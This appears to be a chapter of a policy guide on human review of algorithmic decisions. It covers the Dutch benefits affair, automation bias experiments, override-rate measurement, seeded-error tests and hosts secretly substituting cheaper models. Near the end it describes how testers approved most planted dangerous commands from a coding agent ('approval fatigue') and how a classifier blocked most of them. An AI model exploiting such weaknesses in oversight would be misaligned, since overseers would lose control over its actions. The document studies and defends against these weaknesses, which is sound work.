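The company running a hosted model may also change it or substitute a cheaper one without telling customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of the 24 services checked, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The paper cautions that a failed test suggests substitution but does not prove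 it, and that a service that passes today may use another model tomorrow. Official suppliers may well be more reliable, but a council that buys from a small software firm may not know where that firm gets its model.

Differences also appear among openly documented hosts. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama, Meta's downloadable model, because their answers did not match the expected pattern. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as standing instructions that the host adds to every request. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower precision (with fewer digits) to save money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that two hosts offering the same named model at different precision could be told apart by their text, perfectly in one case and moderately well in another. The study could not separate the effect of precision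 from the effects of the host's other settings, but a customer who tested one host's version should not assume that the results apply to the other's.

*API-TAIL* (2026) aims to detect substitution without accusing honest hosts. The test measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. A host's ordinary settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the test corrects for a common shift and then counts the answers that remain very surprising. In simulated audits of 200 requests, a dishonest host answered 10% of the requests with another model. The test caught the host at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 scenarios, and the requests cost less than 16 cents per audit. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time.

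The test performed worst in a case that matters to deployers, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. It detected this substitution only 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. The tester also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so the test can't be used on closed models. A customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can compare its answers with those from the developer's official service. If the developer changes the model, the customer may have no independent reference and has to rely on its own saved test results and the notice its contract requires.

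Even a good detector will eventually flag an honest supplier if the customer runs it often enough. At a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, twelve independent monthly tests would produce at least one false alarm 58% of the time. After a flag, the council should repeat the test with new requests and ask the supplier which version ran. Until it has an answer, it should send consequential cases to officers without the model's output.

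## Designing the review by a person

Tests can measure how often a council's fraud score is wrong, but they can't identify which new flags are wrong. The council relies on its reviewers for that, and whether they can do it depends largely on the information, time and rules it gives them. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, staff checked applications by hand and could approve them, but nobody told them why they were checking those applications and not others.

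### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority's benefits office began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check. The model learned from earlier applications that the office considered correct or incorrect. It compared each new application with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in a 2020 investigation that the 100 highest-scoring applications each month went to staff, who could not see which indicators had raised the score.

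Staff could still judge whether an application met the rules by checking the data, phoning the parent, asking for documents or inviting the parent to the counter. But they could not judge whether the model had a good reason to select the application, so they could not distinguish a suspicious pattern from a harmless oddity. They also could not tell parents what to disprove. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer.

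One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality data, including this one, which lasted from March 2016 to October 2018 (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The minister accepted the findings. A reviewer who opened a file could see the applicant's nationality, but not that it had helped get the file selected for review.

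The reviewers' verdicts could also make the model worse. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), an assessment of the model's privacy risks, the office took the model's training examples from earlier checks. If a reviewer rejected a sound application because the flag made it look suspicious, the model could learn to flag more applications like it.

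Showing staff the indicators would have solved only part of the problem, because a fully informed reviewer who applied the rules correctly could still have ruined a family. A missing signature or a late payment to the childcare centre was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, blames this "all or nothing" approach on the legislators, the ministries and the courts. The inquiry did not cover the risk profiles, and Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the model either.

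### What reviewers do with bad advice

Reviewers who know that a system may discriminate can still follow it. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the professionals earned more money by choosing well.

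About a third of the professionals decided without AI grades. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a generic one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade, and the instructions warned that relying on the generic system might lead to discrimination.

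The professionals followed the fair and generic systems equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair system favoured neither sex, and those who used the generic system favoured men. The fair system did not remove the nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with either system as without one.

The effect on any one decision was small. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that professionals chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the system graded that applicant two points higher. The paper describes this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But reviewers can reject much of a system's advice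 and still pass on its bias. If the system always preferred the man in 1,000 such pairs of one man and one woman, reviewers would choose about 550 men and 450 women.

Other participants have followed biased advice much more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a 2025 University of Washington experiment in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations. They mirrored the system's racial preferences, even moderate ones, and favoured the preferred group up to 90% of the time. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to depart from the advice. The Italian and German professionals, by contrast, could consider income, education and interview scores, and many had strong views about these factors.

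Reviewers' recent experience may also affect their decisions. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no sign that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert. In one of them, participants were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, though nobody knows how long such alertness lasts.

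Training does not reliably protect people from confident mistakes by a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The experiment measured how doctors respond to mistakes in the advice, so it remains largely relevant to newer models, even though they make fewer mistakes.

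### When an override helps

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault gave some calls the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores the workers saw with the scores the tool should have produced. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the highest scores required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could conflict with what they already knew.

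*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated what would have happened if judges deciding on bail had followed an algorithm's recommendation in the cases where they overrode it. For 90% of the judges, the algorithm would have been more accurate, and most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random. The other 10%, who beat the algorithm, appeared to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking details.

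Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. This shortfall appeared in tasks that involved a decision, while combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something. People improved the result when they were better than the AI to begin with, and worsened it when the AI was better.

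This comparison does not support Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. If an AI system is right 90% of the time, a person 70% and the two together 85%, the combination counts as a loss against the system alone, although it is much better than the person alone. A deployer has to decide which comparison matters. If the law or the stakes rule out letting the software decide alone, the relevant comparison is between officers with the score and officers without it.

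A simple calculation helps to reconcile these results. Suppose a system is wrong in a share w of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong outputs, but also overturns a share f of the right ones. The error rate after review is

w(1 − c) + (1 − w)f

so review reduces the number of errors only if

c·w > f·(1 − w)

The table follows a reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong outputs and overturns 5% of right ones.

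| System's error rate | Error rate after review | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.7% | More errors |
| 5% | 6.8% | More errors |
| 10% | 8.5% | Slightly fewer errors |
| 20% | 12% | Far fewer errors |
| 40% | 19% | Less than half as many errors |

The same person, working equally well, improves a system whose error rate is above about 7.7% and worsens one whose error rate is lower. In Allegheny, the system had become worse and was producing faulty scores, and the workers had other information. Many bail judges, by contrast, were overriding an algorithm that was better than they were.

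Counting all errors equally can be misleading, however. Suppose the system proposes 10,000 refusals, of which 5% are wrong. The reviewer reverses 300 of the 500 wrongful refusals but also pays 475 fraudulent claims, so total errors rise from 500 to 675. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, preventing 300 wrongful refusals is worth as much as preventing 1,200 wrongful payments. That is far more than the 475 the reviewer adds, so the review is well worth having. A council can reflect this difference in its rules by letting officers cancel a proposed refusal on their own judgment, but requiring new evidence before anyone refuses a claim that the system would have paid.

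### Loss of skill

The reviewer's ability to catch errors can also decline over time. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

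The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The doctors were experienced, and the second period covered only about the first three months after the AI was introduced. If the effect is real, a hospital could lose some of its ability to work without the system well before its experienced doctors retire.

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at Anthropic, studied 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later test, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The study measured learning over a single session, so it does not establish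 what happens over a career.

The council in the housing example could respond by having every officer decide some claims each week without a score. New officers could spend their first months working this way. Officers also need to learn how their cases turned out, because practice without feedback can just as easily reinforce bad habits. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

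### Choices in the design of a review

*When the reviewer sees the output.* An officer who reads the file and records a provisional decision before seeing the score can then compare the two. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. In their study of 199 participants, people using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who only received a recommendation with an explanation, but they liked the designs less.

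Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer also has drawbacks. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who committed to an answer first took no longer, but they were less likely to agree with the AI, regardless of whether it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Deciding first therefore suits a system that makes many errors, or errors a reviewer can recognise, better than one that usually outperforms its reviewers.

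Hiding the score achieves little if every file in the pile is there because of a high score. The Dutch staff knew that every application they opened from the model's list had scored high. The council can make officers less sure of a file's score by adding unflagged claims to the pile without marking them. This also shows officers what ordinary files look like, including how many contain a blank field or an odd payment.

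Showing reviewers an explanation of a model's prediction is not enough on its own to protect them from its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by nine points.

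A statement is more useful to a reviewer if evidence in the file could show it to be wrong. An officer who reads "The rent on the form is £200 higher than on the lease" knows to check the lease, but one who sees a bar chart showing that "rent" added 14 points does not. The screen should also show which data are missing and how often flags of this kind turn out to be right. In the earlier example, 15% were right, and an officer who knows this will read the file differently from one who sees only a score of 87.

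Showing reviewers a bad reason helps only if they recognise it as bad. The Dutch office had added the nationality indicator based on what its staff believed they had found in earlier checks, and its reviewers helped choose the model's indicators, so some might have seen "not Dutch" on the screen and agreed. A deployer has to remove unlawful factors before the system reaches its reviewers.

If reviewers must give a written reason only when they override the system, accepting its output becomes the quickest way to finish a file. The council can make the effort more equal by requiring a one-sentence reason for either decision. The sentence should name a fact in the file, because "high score" merely repeats the output. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that people in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to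 answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The study concerned accountability more than paperwork, so written reasons that nobody reads probably won't have the same effect.

Two readers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if they worked independently, but only 60% if they always missed the same ones. In another flight simulation by the same research group, two-person crews followed wrong automated instructions as often as people working alone. The second reader should therefore not see the first reader's decision, and ideally not the score either.

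Second readers also add work, so it makes sense to use them where they matter most. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported a Swedish breast screening trial that did this with more than 105,000 women (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest risk scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% less reading. They could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so the result does not isolate the effect of the second reader. It does show that detection can improve with fewer human readings when the whole process has been designed and tested.

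*Power to stop the system.* A reviewer who corrects the same mistake ten times in a morning needs someone who can act on the pattern. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how a committee responsible for clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital decided to switch off the Epic sepsis model in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, and the model was producing spurious alerts. The council could let any officer put a group of similar flags on hold and require a named manager to respond the same day. It also has to decide in advance what happens to claims during a hold, because officers will hesitate to stop a system if that stops everyone's rent support.

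*Protection for those who disagree.* The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Some Dutch officials did object. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in 2017 that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. In NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), officials are also said to have warned in vain that the later compensation scheme was paying people who were not really victims. At €30,000 or more each, payments to 20,000 parents would come to at least €600 million.

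The evidence for protecting dissenters comes from cases like these, not from experiments. A reasonable minimum is that managers cannot punish officers for honest overrides, and that objections go to someone who did not buy the system and who must answer them in writing.

### How many reviewers

None of these measures works unless reviewers have enough time. Suppose the service flags 600 claims a day and a proper review takes 12 minutes. The reviews would take 120 hours a day. If each officer has six hours a day for reviews after breaks, training and calls, the council needs 20 officers.

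Five officers have only 30 hours a day between them to review 600 claims, or three minutes a claim. In that time an officer might be able to open the file and read the score, but not telephone the tenant. If the officers take the full 12 minutes on each claim, they complete 150 reviews a day and leave 450 undone. After 20 working days, 9,000 claims would be waiting.

Better review also adds to the total:

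| Task | Hours a day | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Review 600 flags for 12 minutes each | 120 | 20 |
| Mix in 60 unflagged claims | 12 | 2 |
| Give the 60 most serious cases a second reader | 12 | 2 |
| Write a reason for each flag (30 seconds) | 5 | About 1 |
| Total | 149 | About 25 |

If one officer in ten is away on a typical day, the council has to employ 28. It should also check the 12-minute figure by timing experienced officers as they work through a sample of flags without a target.

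A council that can afford only five officers should flag only as many claims as they can handle. The Dutch office did this by setting the number of applications it sent to staff according to their capacity. This protects the time for each case, but it also makes the threshold for suspicion depend on the staffing budget. The council should therefore pay the claims that fall below the new threshold, accept some more fraud, and not refuse or suspend a claim merely because nobody has had time to look at it.

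### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human review do more harm than good in their present form. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others stress that officials may depart from the system's output, or require human involvement to be meaningful.

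Green argues that the policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, though most of the research suggests they cannot do so reliably. As a result, Green argues, the policies give governments a reason to adopt tools they should have rejected. An agency can answer doubts about a tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

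He proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual official to the institution, without banning algorithms or letting them decide alone. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the proposed form of review works. It would then have to publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after the justification had gone through public review and been approved. Adding a reviewer would not make a tool acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is unsuited to the decision.

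Defenders of human review can reply that Green's evidence describes badly designed review. Allegheny's workers resisted faulty scores because they had their own sources of information. The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings, and one judge in ten improved on the algorithm. On this view, the law should demand better review rather than give up on it.

The evidence supports Green's first argument as a criticism of general rules. A law that merely requires a person to take part would not distinguish the doctors who accepted planted errors from the workers in Allegheny. The reply does not show that good review is easy to arrange. The Swedish result came from specialists using a tool that had been through trials, and an agency cannot staff its reviews with only the best tenth of its judges.

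His second argument is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools governments would have rejected if they could not have promised human review. The Department of Homeland Security's claim that its border software "merely alerts" agents fits his account, since the agency used its staff's involvement to avoid stricter duties. But an agency might also use a bad tool with no reviewer at all, and some honest claimants would then lose their only chance to have an error corrected before they are refused.

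The Dutch affair supports part of Green's alternative and casts doubt on another part. An agency that had to prove that its review worked would have had to explain how staff could assess a selection they knew nothing about. Public approval might have helped less. Elected politicians had demanded a tough line on fraud and passed the law that made enforcement so harsh, and the parliamentary inquiry holds them partly responsible. The public debate has since changed. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that a state advisory body has called on the government to stop such profiling, which would remove the need for anyone to review its results.

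Green's demand for evidence and his critics' demand for better design are both reasons to run a trial before adoption. The council could take several hundred past claims whose correct outcome investigators have established. Some officers would decide them with the score and others without it, under the time limits and rules the council intends to use. The council would then compare both groups' decisions with those the score alone would produce. If officers with the score refuse more honest tenants than officers without it, then whatever the contract cost, the council should change the review or stop showing officers the score.

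## Measuring whether the review works

A trial before adoption only shows what officers do when they know they are being tested. A year later, they may behave differently because they have a backlog and the score has usually been right. The council therefore has to keep measuring once the system is live. Its software can easily report the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, but that figure is hard to interpret.

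### One override rate, three situations

Suppose a system proposes to pay or refuse each of 1,000 claims and is wrong about 50 of them. The reviewers catch 20% of the errors, which is 10, and wrongly change 2% of the 950 correct proposals, which is 19. They therefore override 29 proposals, or 2.9%. The review raises the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 59, because the reviewers miss 40 errors and add 19.

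A manager who sees only the 2.9% might conclude that the system is good and that the officers are keeping an eye on it. Very different situations produce the same figure:

| Situation | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Correct outputs changed | Overrides | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50 | 10 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 29 | 59 |
| Excellent system, attentive reviewers | 30 | 27 of 30 | 2 of 970 | 29 | 5 |
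| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 20 of 200 | 9 of 800 | 29 | 189 |

The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly override, so the council cannot work out all three from that rate alone. A low rate could mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers are inattentive. To tell which, the council needs cases whose correct answer it has established independently.

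The easiest place to start is with the overrides. When a claim can only be paid or refused, review can change the number of errors only where an officer overrode the system. An investigator can therefore work out the net effect by determining the right answer for the 29 overridden claims, without knowing which answer came from the officer and without opening the other 971 files. Here 10 overrides were right and 19 were wrong, so the review added nine errors. One batch is weak evidence, since officers whose overrides were right half the time would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time. Four batches in the same proportions, with 40 right and 76 wrong, would leave little doubt that the overrides were adding errors.

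This check doesn't reveal the 40 errors that the reviewers accepted. It also works only if the council has kept the system's original proposals. Azevedo, who described how a corrector's work can mask a system's weakness, recommends separate records of the system's own accuracy and the accuracy of the delivered work, and would let only the first determine how much the system may handle. He also derives the share of outputs that somebody must review to reach a target:

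(target accuracy − system's accuracy) / (system's error rate × catch rate)

For 98% of decisions to be right, the council in the example would need 0.03 / (0.05 × 0.2) = 3 times as many reviews as there are claims, so it cannot reach that target. Even if the officers reviewed every claim and never changed a correct output to a wrong one, only 96% of decisions would be right. To reach 98%, they would have to catch 60% of the errors.

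### Overrides in Poland and Spain

The Polish tool that sorted job seekers into three categories of support is the best-known case of a very low override rate. According to GISWatch, clerks interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored every entry from 0 to 8 and used the total to choose the category. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. HIIG, a German internet research institute, notes that the rules made changes difficult.

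The low override rate was a good result if the aim was to limit clerks' discretion. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that supporters presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments after criticism of how clerks had used that discretion. But the rate doesn't measure whether people ended up in the right category. Checking that would require an independent assessment of a sample of them.

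People can also influence the result before the system produces an output to override. Panoptykon obtained the questions and scoring rules after a court dispute, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that some unemployed people then used them to game the results. If a job seeker chooses a different answer, or a clerk enters one, the category can change without anyone recording an override.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The score influences how much protection she gets. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that officers accepted about 95% of the scores, although they could overrule them. A judicial review covered 98 women who were killed after the system had assessed them, and 55 of them had scores of negligible or low risk.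 Officials credit VioGén with a fall in repeat attacks and believe that more women would have died without it.

The 55 deaths are a reason to examine low scores closely, but they don't give an error rate, because they leave out the women with low scores who were not attacked again. High scores are hard to judge from outcomes too. If a woman with a high score is protected and the protection works, she isn't attacked again, and the score looks like a false alarm. The police would learn more by having a second trained officer assess a random sample of files with the score hidden, and counting how often that officer sees a higher risk than the first officer recorded.

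### Time per case

Short review times can show that a review did not take place. If reading a file takes at least a minute and officers spend six seconds per case on average, they cannot have read more than a tenth of the files.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors were using PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a system that compares a test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it appropriate. Former employees said that doctors signed off the mismatches in batches, and one doctor described submitting 50 in 10 seconds. If opening and reading a patient's file takes even one minute, the doctors could have read at most 2% of the files in the time they spent.

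Cigna disputes this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors review the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes a company statement that the reviews take place only after treatment and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim.

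Even by Cigna's account, the doctors compared the claim with a policy and did not consult the patient's full record. This comparison can be quick and accurate if the only question is whether a code is on a list. Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer later found that the test was medically necessary. A supervisor who checked only whether the refusal followed the list might have recorded no error, so a deployer has to decide what counts as a correct answer before it measures anything.

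The lawsuit has not settled how long the doctors spent. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California had to take most of the patients' allegations as true. Cigna had promised in its plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that this did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and added that a doctor could not even oversee the algorithm in the alleged 1.2 seconds. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, and found that three of the six patients' claims had not gone through PxDx. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to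 Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a timetable for arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

Long review times are much weaker evidence, because an officer can leave a file open during lunch. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of six minutes may come from spending twelve minutes on half the claims and almost no time on the rest. The council should therefore look at the share of decisions made in less time than it would take to read the file. It should not turn the average into a target. A later ProPublica article, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reports that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation request. One former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues saying they could not do the cases well in that time.

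Whether a short check is enough depends on what the reviewer needs to establish. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred targets by hand and found that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

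The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own rules. The public evidence does not settle which account is right. If the officers' account is accurate, 20 seconds may have been enough to notice that a target was a woman, but even a careful check of the target's sex could not show that a man was not a militant. The reported 10% is the error rate before review, and neither account includes an error rate after review.

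### Seeded errors

Seeding errors, which means placing cases known to be wrong among real ones, directly measures how many errors reviewers catch. The council could take 60 old claims whose correct outcomes investigators have established, attach a wrong proposal to each, and slip them into the officers' queues over three months. The software has to intercept the decisions on these claims before they reach a tenant or affect a payment.

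If the officers catch 12 of the 60, their catch rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%. Even an interval this wide can show whether review reduces errors. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and the officers wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs, they must catch more than 38% of its errors for review to reduce the total, and 38% is above the top of the interval.

The 2% also has to be estimated, so the council should plant claims with correct proposals too. It needs more than 60 of these, because officers who left all 60 unchanged could still be wrongly changing as many as 5% of correct outputs.

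Anthropic has run a large seeded test on people who supervise coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. Its agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so the figure alone has the same weakness as the council's 2.9%.

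The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

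An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it missed, about 5%. A person checking after the classifier would therefore have added less than you would expect from the 13.6%. A deployer with several layers of checking should measure what its reviewers catch among the errors that get past the other layers.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the requests with its own classifier, which is a reason for some caution in reading them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The article also gives no comparable figures for how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier would have blocked. These matter because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval.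 Some may want something different, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch problems, but it suggests that people review a single plan more carefully than a command late in a long series.

### Deciding a random sample again

Seeding only tests for errors that somebody thought to plant. To find other errors, the council can have a second officer decide a random sample of finished claims from the original files, without seeing the score or the first decision.

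In the example, where 59 of 1,000 final decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about 18 wrong decisions, and the 95% interval for the error rate would run from roughly 4% to 9%. That is precise enough to show that the council is missing a 2% target, but far too imprecise to show that review raised the error rate from 5% to 5.9%. The check of overridden claims is better for that comparison because it covers only the claims where review changed the decision.

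When two officers disagree, a third person has to determine which of them is wrong, ideally with new evidence such as a call to the landlord. If the second officer also errs 5% of the time, independently of the first, the two will disagree on about 10% of claims, and the second officer will be wrong in nearly half of those. Comparing their decisions will still miss errors that both officers make.

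For each sampled claim, the council should record the system's proposal, the final decision and the settled answer. It can then use the same files to calculate the error rate with and without review. It should count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, because they do different amounts of harm.

Deciding 300 claims a second time, at an hour each, would take 300 hours a year. That is about a twentieth of the time the council would spend reviewing each of its 5,850 flagged claims for an hour.

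### How the figures go wrong

A manager worried about rubber-stamping may demand more overrides. If the council in the example required a 5% override rate, its officers would need 21 more overrides for every 1,000 claims. If they chose these at random from the claims they would otherwise have accepted, they would correct about one more error and introduce about 20, raising total errors from 59 to 78. A target for agreement, like the one reported for staff using nH Predict, artificially lowers the override rate. The rate can still prompt useful questions. If one officer changes 10% of outputs and a colleague with similar claims changes none, someone should read a sample of both officers' files.

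Seeded tests fail when officers learn to recognise the planted cases, perhaps because the dates are old or the cases always arrive on a Monday. If officers recognise a quarter of the planted errors and catch 20% of the rest, they will appear to catch 40%, twice their real rate. The council can ask officers after each round to guess which claims were planted. It can also compare the share of planted errors they caught with the share of real errors they caught in the random sample. A large gap means the planted errors are recognisable or easier to catch than real ones.

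The supplier often holds the records needed for these measurements. The public learned of the 1.2 seconds from internal Cigna documents, and by August 2026 the company had produced nearly 2.1 million pages for the lawsuit. Panoptykon had to use freedom of information law to get the Polish scoring rules. A supplier also has some freedom in what it counts, for example whether opening and closing a file counts as "reviewing" it. The council should record the proposals, decisions and times on its own computers. Someone who neither manages the officers nor works for the supplier should choose the samples.

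### What to publish and when to stop

A deployer should publish at least these figures every quarter, separately for each version of the system:

- the error rate before and after review, with its margin of uncertainty, for each kind of error and for each group large enough to measure
- the share of seeded errors that reviewers caught, and the share of correct outputs that they spoiled
- the override rate, together with the share of overrides that an independent check found to be right
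- the share of decisions that took less time than reading the file would
- who chose the samples, who settled the correct answers and who employed them

The seeded claims should stay secret while they are in use. Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, as part of the record that courts examine. The figures on review belong in the same file, because an evaluation of the software alone would count 50 errors in the example and leave out the 19 that people added.

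Before it sees any results, the council also needs to decide which results would make it stop using the system. Suppose it allows at most 2% of final decisions to be wrong, and the system's own error rate in tests is 5%. Even at a catch rate of 32%, the top of the interval from the seeded test, officers would miss 34 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 claims. That would make 3.4% of final decisions wrong, before counting any errors the officers add. The council should then stop using the system's proposals for these decisions.

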